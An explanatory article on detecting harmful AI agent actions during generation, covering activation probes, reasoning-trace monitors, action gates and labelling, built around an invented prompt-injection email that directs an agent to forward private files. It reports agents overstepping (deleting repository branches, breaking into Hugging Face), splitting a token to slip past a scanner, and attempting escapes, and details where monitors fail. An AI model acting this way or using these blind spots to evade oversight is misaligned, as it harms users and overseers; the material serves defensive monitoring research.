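# Detecting misbehaviour while an AI agent is still generating, before its action executes

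## What happens between the first reasoning token and the executed action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as those for searching a mailbox, running a shell command, editing a file or sending a message. Many current agents run on reasoning models, which write a long stretch of working text before they answer or act. The interval between the first word of that text and a tool executing a command often lasts seconds or minutes, and nothing outside the model has changed yet. Researchers working on detecting misbehaviour during generation study whether a second system, monitoring the model in that interval, can tell that a harmful action is coming or already taking shape and raise an alarm in time to act on it.

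An agent can take such actions without malice. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about its coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may overstep what the user would approve while trying to help, misjudge how much a command will affect, follow instructions that someone planted in a document, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's internal log includes many cases of overstepping. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository.

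### From tokens to an executed call

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model processes everything in its context (its instructions, the user's request, any documents it has opened, and its own text so far) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the process. At any point in a run, the later tokens have not been chosen, but the model's state may make some continuations far likelier than others. Early warning depends on this, though the random choice at each step means the run can still go another way.

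A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before its answer or tool call. Much of the literature calls it the chain of thought. A prefix is the part of the trace written so far. The model generates the trace like any other output, and special markers show the surrounding software where it starts and stops.

A tool call is also text. The model writes a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, for instance `forward_files(folder="Contracts", to="...")`, and then stops. No files are forwarded until a separate program, often called the harness, parses the text and runs the corresponding function. The harness then adds the result to the model's context, and generation resumes. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

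Because execution is a separate step, other software can check an action before it runs. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. When Codex needs access beyond those limits, it requests approval from a reviewer, either a person or a second model, and the action runs only if the reviewer approves it.

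### An invented example: the planted email

For example, a user might ask an office agent with access to a company's mailbox and file store to summarise the morning's emails from suppliers. One of these emails has a line below the signature telling AI assistants to forward the "Contracts" folder to an outside address for verification. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the agent will read.

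The agent opens the email and then reasons for 2,000 tokens. For the first several hundred, it sorts the suppliers and plans the summary. Then it mentions the verification request, considers whether it is routine, and decides to treat it as part of the job. Next, the agent writes a 60-token call that would forward the private files, and the harness is ready to run it. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the reasoning takes 40 seconds and the call takes a little over one.

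The planted line is in the model's context from the start, but in many other runs the model would read the same email and ignore the line. Exposure (the model has seen the line), commitment (it is on course to obey it) and onset (it has begun to obey it) are different events, and a monitor that detects one may be useless for detecting another.

### What a probe and a trace monitor read

The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from activations, such as whether the text concerns a cyberattack.

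In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the usual set-up at Google DeepMind. They run labelled texts through the model, collect the activation at every token from one fixed layer near the middle, and fit the probe so that its scores match the labels. The simplest version is a linear probe, which gives a token with activation x the score σ(w·x + b), where w is a learned vector of weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can intervene instead of letting generation continue. Kramár and colleagues average w·x over all the tokens of a prompt before applying the threshold, but a probe that runs during generation can average only over the tokens produced so far.

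Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model computes anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the computation required. It is therefore practical for a probe to score every token, including those in the supplier's email, which the model processes before the agent writes anything. But neither study tested early warning. Kramár and colleagues classified incoming prompts and left model outputs to future work, while McKenzie and colleagues tested whether an interaction was high-stakes, which can be true of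 a conversation about medication even when the model behaves well.

A trace monitor is a language model or text classifier that reads the agent's reasoning trace, in this case while the agent is still writing it. It can only assess text that the agent has already written. An operator might run it after each sentence or every few hundred tokens. If one reading takes three seconds and nobody pauses the agent, the agent in the example will write another 150 tokens before the monitor returns a verdict. The advantage of a trace monitor is that its evidence is in words, which a person can check.

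Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind proposes to monitor activations as well as reasoning traces, because researchers have found that traces do not always match what the model is computing. The company compares this to reading a person's emotions from a brain scan. The comparison probably overstates what a probe can do, since a probe measures only how closely the current activations resemble the examples in its training data and gives no reason for its score.

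### Recall, precision, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose that ten agent runs have finished, four of them with a harmful call, and that a monitor has given each run one score.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Harmful | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

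With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor fires on runs A to E. Recall, the share of harmful runs that it catches, is three of four, or 75%. Precision, the share of alarms raised on harmful runs, is three of five, or 60%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs on which it fires, is two of six, or 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes both false alarms, but the monitor then misses run D, so recall falls to 50%.

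AUROC measures how well the scores rank harmful runs above harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. Pairing each of the four harmful runs with each of the six harmless ones gives 24 pairs. The harmful run has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If ten of 10,000 runs are harmful, the same monitor at the 0.5 threshold catches seven or eight of them and flags 3,330 harmless runs, so about one alarm in 440 is right. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it gives equal weight to parts of the ranking that no operator could use. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, their best probe caught 43% of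 the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

### Warning, detecting and judging

All these measures apply to a score, and the score can answer quite different questions depending on when the monitor produces it.

At token 400 of the example, the trace contains only a plan for the summary. A monitor that fires here does so before the failure begins, so it is predicting text the model has not yet written. Even if the monitor reads the model's state very well, its prediction can be wrong, because the model may still ignore the planted request.

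By token 1,500, the trace contains arguments for sending the folder. Detecting the failure under way means finding evidence that already exists, so the important measure is how soon the alarm follows that evidence. A monitor that fires only at token 1,990 detects the problem less than a second before the call.

Once the call is complete, the monitor judges finished text. This is the easiest of the three tasks because the monitor has the whole trace, including closing sentences that may state the plan outright. A high AUROC on finished traces is therefore weak evidence about early detection, since the score may depend almost entirely on the last fifty tokens, which a monitor at token 400 doesn't have yet. Measuring early detection requires testing the monitor on prefixes.

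### The baseline: a gate in front of execution

An action gate holds a finished tool call until a monitor clears it. In the example, the monitor could examine the user's request, all 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the call itself, including the folder and the outside address, before any file left the company.

| Moment in the example | Probe | Trace monitor | Action gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
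| Email opened, no reasoning yet | Activations on the email | Nothing | Nothing |
| Token 1,000 | Activations so far | Half the trace | Nothing |
| Call written, not executed | All activations | Whole trace | Whole trace and finished call |

The gate is the baseline that any early monitor must beat. If the gate would also have stopped the files from being forwarded, stopping them sooner is not an improvement in itself, since the gate has more evidence and might raise fewer false alarms. The early monitor has to catch runs that the gate misses or gain something from the earlier alarm. Whether stopping early is worth more than waiting is a separate question.

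Working gates already exist, and the best documented one operates without reading the agent's reasoning. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, a classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's example, which is similar to the office example, a file contains instructions to send a set of secrets to a web address, and the agent tries to follow them. The classifier can block the call without seeing the file, because nothing the user said authorises it. When Anthropic put the prose and tool results back, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's tests of overstepping. A gate that reads the whole trace is therefore not necessarily the strongest, and a fair test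 would compare an early monitor with whichever version of the gate does best on the same runs.

Anthropic's fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. Adding a slower pass, which generates written reasoning about whatever the filter flagged, cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases of overstepping. The 17% represents about nine misses, too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

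Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a gate that reviews only actions crossing the sandbox boundary (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to review and the reviewer denied seven. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overstepping actions and 99.3% of those that came from three kinds of prompt injection. They warn that a model hiding its intent could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check, and they say chain-of-thought monitoring is a necessary complement. This is the most promising use for an early monitor, because it covers cases where the finished call looks innocent.

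A person clicking "approve" is a much weaker standard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, but the gap is wide enough that beating a human approver is weak evidence that an early monitor works well.

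### What developers report doing in 2026

In 2026, developers described monitoring whole runs and checking actions before execution, but said much less about raising alarms in the middle of a trace. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a monitor that reviews the full sequence of an agent's actions as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI built it after an agent split an access token into fragments to get past a scanner. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is extending chain-of-thought monitoring, and aims to cover every workload that has tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. It also claims, in hindsight,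 that the expanded system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also from August, reports a real-time classifier for its test environments that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic monitors most other internal agent use offline. Google DeepMind runs a live monitor on its Gemini Spark agent, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, and Kramár and colleagues report that probes against misuse are deployed in Gemini. A 30-minute notice can help with an intrusion that unfolds over days, but it would come too late for the office agent, which would have forwarded the folder within its first minute.

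## Defining the misbehaviour and the moment it begins

Training a monitor for the office agent requires example runs labelled harmful or harmless. Training only fits the monitor's scores to these labels, so the monitor can learn any difference that separates the two groups. For example, if the agent forwarded the folder in every harmful run and the harmless runs are ordinary ones with no planted email, a monitor that detects only the planted line will separate the groups perfectly. Once deployed, it will raise an alarm whenever the agent reads such an email, even if the agent ignores it.

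The label therefore has to stand for one particular event in the run, and the office example offers five.

| Event | In the office example | Where the label comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | The model processes the planted line before writing token 1 | The known text of the attack |
| Considering the act | The trace takes up the request, at about token 900 | Someone reading the trace |
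| Commitment | The run becomes set to forward the folder, at some point before token 2,000 | What the run goes on to do |
| First harmful token (onset) | The outside address appears in the call, at about token 2,040 | The call, compared with what the user asked for |
| Execution | The harness runs the call, after token 2,060 | The harness's log |

### How ambiguous each event is

Exposure is easy to label when the researchers planted the text themselves. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, mark a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contains an attack, regardless of what the model does next. They trained linear probes on activations from just before the model's first output token. On tasks, attacks and agent instructions absent from training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight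 open models, though choosing the best layer on the same test data slightly inflates these figures. They chose to label only the latest tool result, so the label turns negative as soon as the agent opens a clean document, even though the planted email stays in the context for the rest of the task. If the office agent read a harmless second email before forwarding the folder, the turn with the harmful call would count as unexposed.

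The moment when the model considers the act is harder to mark, because a trace can list the request among the email's contents without weighing it, or never discuss the danger. Dong and colleagues examined the reasoning in 634 exposed turns that their probe had detected and found two main kinds of failure. In one, the risk never came up. In the other, the model recognised the risk but its next action didn't change.

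Whether a model has committed to a harmful action depends on what it would go on to do. Annotators usually label commitment by checking whether the model eventually makes the harmful call, but this labels the whole run and doesn't show where in it the model committed. A sentence such as "I'll forward the folder as requested" is good evidence, but the model may reverse itself later, or may have committed long before writing it. To locate the point, an annotator can cut the trace in several places and generate, for example, 20 continuations from each. If three of the 20 forward the folder from token 900, and 18 do so from token 1,400, commitment mostly formed between those tokens. Someone still has to decide what share of the continuations must be harmful for the model to count as committed.

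The onset of misbehaviour depends on what counts as the failure. A call to `forward_files` could be legitimate, so an unauthorised transfer first becomes visible when the agent writes the outside address. If the user had no use for the tool at all, the tool's name would be enough. An operator who also counts the plan as a failure would put onset at the sentence in which the agent adopts it. If that sentence is at token 1,400 and the address is at token 2,040, an alarm at token 1,500 is 100 tokens late measured from the plan, or 540 tokens early measured from the address. Annotators can mark both positions, as long as every reported lead is labelled with the one it is measured from.

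The log shows when an action executed, but the damage may come later. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore records three steps in each unsafe run: the first at which the risk is observable, the one that breaks the policy, and the last at which stopping would still prevent the harm. If the office agent moved the contracts to a public folder and sent out the link two steps later, the move would break the policy, and stopping the agent as it was about to send the link might be the last chance to prevent harm. In a safe run, the correct decision at every step is to continue, so the labels can conflict when a safe and an unsafe run share a prefix. If annotators place the first sign of risk at the planted email in the unsafe run, the same email gets the opposite label in a run where the agent ignores it. A monitor given only the prefix cannot match both labels.

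Hindsight is another problem. *PASTABench* (2026) uses a language model to mark the first clear risk signal and the moment of irreversible harm, and instructs it to rely on the evidence available at each round. But the model sees the completed trajectory, so it has to disregard how the run ended. People find timing labels difficult too. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), one annotator marked 53 of the 56 actions in a coding run as needing clarification. The researchers discarded those labels and had the annotator start again with a brief stressing that interventions should be rare. This is a single annotator on a single run, but it shows how much the wording of a brief can affect the labels. Labelling errors also affect timing scores. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) scores alerts against a marked point of divergence in 9,429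 code-agent runs, so misplacing that point changes the measured delay of every monitor.

### Sinha's test of exposure against commitment

In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) tested how much the choice of label matters. The study uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. In one case, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first. Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 40 user tasks, each in one clean version and six versions with different injected goals. Of the 240 attacked cases, 141 ended in an unsafe call.

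A fixed rule labels a run unsafe if the model's first tool call names a tool from a set associated with the injected goal. When Sinha reapplied the rule to the saved outputs, it reproduced all 280 labels. However, the rule misses attacks that change only a call's arguments. If the user had asked the office agent to forward a folder and the planted line had changed only the address, the run would be labelled safe.

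Each case has three steps, and the tool call is the third, so a warning can come at most two steps ahead. Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, with the 141 unsafe cases against all the others. The probe averages the activations in each group and scores a new case by its relative distance from the two averages. It ranked every case in which the model was attacked but behaved safely above every clean case, giving an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting exposure to an attack. Using only the steps before the call, it ranked unsafe cases above attacked-but-safe ones with an AUROC of 0.672. At its threshold, it flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the call, but also all 99 attacked-but-safe cases.

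A test that mixes clean and attacked cases can make a monitor that only detects exposure to an attack look much better at detecting misbehaviour than it is. On Sinha's 280 cases, a score that detected exposure perfectly and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.64, because it would rank the unsafe cases above the 40 clean ones and level with the 99 attacked-but-safe ones. Adding 900 clean cases to the test would raise its AUROC to 0.95.

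Sinha then removed the clean cases and trained only on the 141 unsafe and 99 attacked-but-safe ones, again using only the steps before the call. The score for the same kind of probe rose from 0.672 to 0.763. A logistic probe, which learns a weight for each activation value, reached 0.853. So about half of the improvement came with the new training contrast and half with a stronger classifier. Sinha calls the training contrast the dominant bottleneck, which seems too strong given these figures.

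A text classifier with no access to activations did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.855. It counts words and word pairs in the visible prompt and gives more weight to the rarer ones.

Both results come from cross-validation, which divides the cases into five parts (folds) and tests on each after training on the other four. If the division is random, the yoga question can appear in training with one attack and in testing with another, so a classifier can score better by learning which user tasks tend to end in unsafe calls. Keeping all the cases from one user task in the same fold removes this advantage, and the logistic probe falls to 0.795 and the text classifier to 0.780. These scores better estimate how the monitors would do on a new task, and the gap between them is well within the uncertainty.

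Sinha repeated the experiment on two other 7B models, Mistral and OLMo-2, with 480 attacked cases each. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC, first with random folds and then with folds grouped by task.

| Model | Mixed training: exposure | Mixed training: coming unsafe call | Exposed cases only: logistic probe | Exposed cases only: text classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 / 0.795 | 0.855 / 0.780 |
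| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 / 0.856 | 0.945 / 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 / 0.905 | 0.921 / 0.905 |

The Mistral figure of 0.282 means that the probe usually scored clean cases above attacked-but-safe ones. Of Mistral's 353 harmless training cases, 313 were attacked but safe, so the probe had mainly learned to separate those from unsafe cases. On OLMo-2, the mixed contrast captured both exposure and commitment, and changing the contrast while keeping the simpler probe only raised its score from 0.785 to 0.792. Mixed training therefore doesn't always produce an exposure detector. But for all three models, a single AUROC on mixed data can't show which event a probe responds to.

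The text classifier's strong performance also affects what "commitment" can mean here. Sinha generated each call deterministically, so the same prompt always gave the same result. A classifier could therefore do well by learning which combinations of task and attack tend to work on the model, without detecting any decision. Such a classifier would still make useful forecasts, but it could not distinguish two runs of the same prompt that end differently. The models also wrote at most 80 tokens, so the study can't show where commitment forms in a 2,000-token trace.

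Sinha trained another classifier on a separate model's written descriptions of the activations. After mixed training, it separated unsafe from attacked-but-safe cases with an AUROC of 0.934 when it could use the step containing the call, and 0.556 when it could not. Almost all of its apparent skill therefore came from that step.

### Other things a probe can pick up

Sinha suggests that the training contrast may explain an earlier negative result from *Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, June 2026). According to Sinha, Fomin, David and LeVi found a direction in the activations that perfectly separated constructed examples, but it flagged none of the cases in two sets, of 143 and 342, where the model went on to act unsafely.

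The threshold's position may partly explain the zero alarms, since scores can rank cases usefully and still all fall below it. Sinha also reports that the best probe for future behaviour in that study had an AUROC of 0.801, close to the 0.795 that Sinha's probe reached on new tasks. The datasets differ and Sinha did not rerun the earlier study, so the match may be a coincidence. But the two studies disagree less about how predictable unsafe actions are than their titles suggest. Both also found that perfect separation of attacked from clean examples does little to predict what the model will do.

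Perfect separation may not mean that a probe has detected an attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to detect malicious banners in screenshots given to a computer-use agent, and it reached an AUC of 0.998 against clean screens. When they replaced the malicious instruction with gibberish of equal length, in the same banner and position, the probe could no longer reliably tell the two versions apart. They had only 20 test pairs, so a moderate difference is still possible. For attacks planted in text, a classifier that received only four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, separated the cases perfectly, while the activation probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. In paired training data, the extra length alone can reveal the label, although a deployed monitor would have no clean version to compare with.

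A probe may also respond to ordinary tool use. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with no attacker present. They had each model answer questions without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this label with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Sinha cites the result as a warning that a probe trained on attacked and clean cases may merely detect that a tool call is imminent. But Sun and colleagues measured whether a tool was needed, which doesn't always match whether the model calls one. Their smallest model made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve without a tool.

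Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about imminent calls in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb, so that Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function but replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations at layer 24 to get a vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations made it begin a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt. In longer customer-service conversations with many tools, it produced a call on 70% of turns that would otherwise have been text replies, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Gong and colleagues used the vector to control the model rather than monitor it, but a probe could also learn to use this signal.

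Training only on exposed cases does not remove the problem. Under Sinha's label, an attacked case is safe if the model calls a permitted tool or no tool. If safe cases end in a text reply more often than unsafe ones, the retrained probe can partly separate the two by detecting that some call is coming. It would then tend to fire before the office agent's legitimate calls too.

### Why a decodable intention need not become an action

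A high AUROC shows that a classifier outside the model can extract some information from its activations, but not that the rest of the model uses that information to choose the next token. In *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), probes on small Qwen2.5 models identified, with an AUROC above 0.99, which tasks needed a tool, but the models failed to call one in more than 80% of these cases. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations of the 1.5B model raised the probability of starting a call by about 5.5 percentage points on average, so the signal influenced the choice but did not determine it. Sun and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which models called tools even when their activations indicated that they did not need them.

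The same gap appears when a model judges harm. *SEAM* (2026) asked computer-use agents whether to stop or proceed at a harmful step, and compared their answers with what they did on the same tasks. After answering "stop", the agents still carried out the harmful step in 16% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. After answering "proceed", they did so in 75% to 95% of runs. In the two models tested both with and without reasoning, turning reasoning on reduced the share of runs that went ahead after a "stop" answer from 68% to 48% and from 62% to 16%. An agent's answer is evidence of what it will do, but predictions based on the answer alone would often be wrong.

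Asking the model to forecast its own compliance does not work well either. When Sinha asked Qwen to estimate from the same prompt whether it would comply, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.615, although it recognised exposure almost perfectly (0.985). Dong and colleagues rewrote attacks until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B, and their exposure probe still detected the planted instructions from the model's activations with an AUROC of 0.999.

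A long reasoning trace also gives the agent more opportunity to abandon the action after a probe fires. An intention score of 0.9 therefore means a 90% chance of the action only if someone has calibrated the score against outcomes.

### A labelling procedure

The operator should first define the failure as a rule about the finished call, covering the tool, its arguments and what the user authorised. The agent then generates its own runs while the monitor records scores without interrupting, because a run that the monitor stops has no outcome to label. Each prompt should run several times at the randomness setting used in deployment. If the agent forwards the folder in four runs out of ten, those ten runs are especially useful for training because they share the same prompt, so a classifier can't separate them by learning which emails tend to trigger the forwarding.

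The harmless examples need to rule out each of the shortcuts above:

- Exposed runs in which the agent ignores the planted line. These are the main comparison for commitment.
- Exposed runs in which the agent considers the request and rejects it. Without them, a trace monitor can learn to fire whenever the reasoning mentions the request.
- Runs with a legitimate call at the same stage, including `forward_files` to an address the user supplied. Gu and colleagues build similar pairs, in which a safe run shares the unsafe run's goal and prefix but differs in one detail, such as the recipient or a permission.
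- Runs in which harmless text of the same length replaces the attack. Some of this text should contain ordinary instructions, such as a supplier's request to confirm receipt.
- Clean runs. Most real traffic looks like this, so the test set needs plenty of them, scored separately from the exposed runs. Sinha's retrained probes saw no clean cases in training, and Sinha did not measure how often they would fire on clean traffic.

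All runs of one user task, along with their paired variants and every prefix cut from them, belong on the same side of the split between training and test data, because two prefixes of the same trace that differ by 50 tokens are nearly the same example. It also helps to keep some attack wordings and goals out of the training data entirely, as Dong and colleagues did in their strictest test. Training a text classifier on the same split shows how much of the result the visible words can explain. This check matters even for predicting which tool a request needs. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a text encoder given only the user's request did about as well as the model's activations.

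When an agent considers the act and then rejects it, the trace needs separate labels for exposure, consideration and commitment. Suppose the office agent raises the request at token 900, says at token 1,100 that it may be routine, and decides at token 1,300 to leave it alone. The run is positive for exposure throughout, positive for consideration from token 900 to token 1,300, and negative for commitment, and it has no onset. An alarm at token 1,100 is therefore correct if the monitor is meant to detect consideration, but false if it is meant to predict the call.

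If the agent writes that it will forward the folder and then changes its mind, the annotator should mark both sentences and still label the outcome as safe. Sampling continuations from the point between those sentences can show how dangerous the prefix was. If 14 of 20 continuations forward the folder, 0.7 is a better training target for that prefix than 0 or 1, even though the agent didn't forward it in this run. To limit hindsight bias, annotators should read the trace one sentence at a time with the ending hidden. If two annotators choose different sentences, keeping both positions gives a range for the monitor's lead rather than a falsely exact number.

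## Building a probe that scores every token

Once the office agent's runs have labels, the operator can train a probe on them. The operator chooses where in the model to record activations, fits a classifier that scores each token, and decides how to combine the scores as new tokens arrive. This last choice largely determines how quickly the probe reacts and what triggers false alarms.

### Recording activations and choosing a layer

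The operator runs the labelled traces through the model again and saves the activation at every token. A language model computes each activation from only the current token and the text before it, so the activation at token 400 is the same, apart from rounding, whether or not the trace continues. The saved activations therefore match what a live probe would have read at each token. One layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, or about 17 million for a 2,060-token office run. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing the activations on disk if the probe reads only one layer, because researchers can then try many probe designs without rerunning the large model.

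McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer for their probe by cross-validation on the training data. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly, so a neighbouring layer would probably have done almost as well.

A probe can also read different parts of a layer. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which most probes read. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, instead read the components' outputs and joined those from all layers into one long vector, so they didn't have to choose a layer. Their main probes detect requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. They report log-space AUROC, which covers only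 false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and plots them on a logarithmic scale. On chemical requests, probes that read MLP outputs scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes that read the residual stream. On biological requests, the best component gained only 1.5 to 3.6 points, and which component was best depended on the model.

### Fitting the classifier

A logistic classifier gives the activation xₜ at token t a raw score sₜ = w·xₜ + b, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a probability pₜ. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the example is harmful and 2.30 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes influence the fit most.

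A probe can also pass the activation through its own small MLP before scoring it. The result then depends on the random seed used in training, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by a median of only 0.003, whereas switching from a simple averaged linear probe to the best design reduced it from 0.064 to 0.025. McKenzie and colleagues improved probes trained on synthetic conversations by adding just 32 labelled samples from the setting where the probe would be used.

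### Combining scores over time

A single token's score is a weak basis for an alarm. In the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, probes that scored only the last token did consistently worse than those that combined the whole text. The main ways of combining the scores of the first n tokens are:

- **Running mean:** Mₙ = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n.
- **Exponential moving average:** Eₙ = α·sₙ + (1 − α)·Eₙ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0. A smaller α gives older tokens more influence.
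- **Maximum:** Xₙ = max(s₁, …, sₙ).
- **Attention pooling:** Aₙ = [exp(a₁)·v₁ + … + exp(aₙ)·vₙ] / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)]. The probe learns one vector that determines each token's weight, through aₜ = q·xₜ, and another that determines its value, through vₜ = v·xₜ.

Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can update attention pooling at each new token without recalculating over all the earlier ones. If aₙ is the attention score of token n, vₙ is its value, and Zₙ is the sum of exp(aᵢ) over the first n tokens, the new average is Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ + (exp(aₙ)/Zₙ)·(vₙ − Aₙ₋₁). The probe therefore only needs to store the previous average and sum, however long the trace becomes. Because Zₙ keeps growing, a late token needs a larger exp(aₙ) than an early one to move the average equally far.

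Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5 and a probe gives two ten-token passages the scores below, converted to values between 0 and 1. The spike in one passage might come from the word "verification" in a harmless summary, and the slow rise in the other from reasoning that gradually turns towards forwarding the folder.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
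| One spike | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slow rise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The next table shows the result of applying each rule after every token. The moving average uses α = 0.4. Attention pooling weights each token by exp(3p), where p is the token's score, though a trained probe would learn its weights.

| Rule | Spike: highest value | Spike: value at token 10 | Slow rise: value at token 10 | Slow rise: first alarm |
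| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running mean | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.46 | None |
| Mean of the last three tokens | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Token 8 |
| Exponential moving average | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.75 | Token 8 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Token 7 |
| Attention pooling | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.66 | Token 9 |

The running mean never fires, because the early low scores keep it below the threshold even when the last token scores 0.9. The maximum fires on both passages. The moving average and the three-token mean don't fire on the spike, and they detect the slow rise one token later than the maximum. But if the spike were real evidence, such as a single token that commits the agent to the outside address, both of these rules would miss it.

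Attention pooling also fires on the spike, at token 4. If harmless tokens kept arriving, its score would drop below 0.5 at token 13, so a system that checked only at the end of a long text would miss the spike, while a live monitor would already have flagged it. When a monitor checks the threshold after every token, the highest score so far determines whether it fires, whichever pooling rule produced that score.

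### Long contexts in the Gemini probes

The spike fades under attention pooling, which becomes a serious problem when a prompt is very long. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. They had inserted a request for help with a cyberattack into some of these long prompts. They set each threshold using validation data with no long prompts.

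| Monitor | Long-context attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, with a maximum replacing the average | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention averages in ten-token windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
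| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean fails because a long prompt dilutes the scores of a short attack. If 1,000 attack tokens each score +5 and 899,000 others score −1, the mean is −0.99, almost the same as with no attack. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a false spike on any one of the 900,000 tokens can then cause a false alarm. The moving average also raised false alarms, in 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

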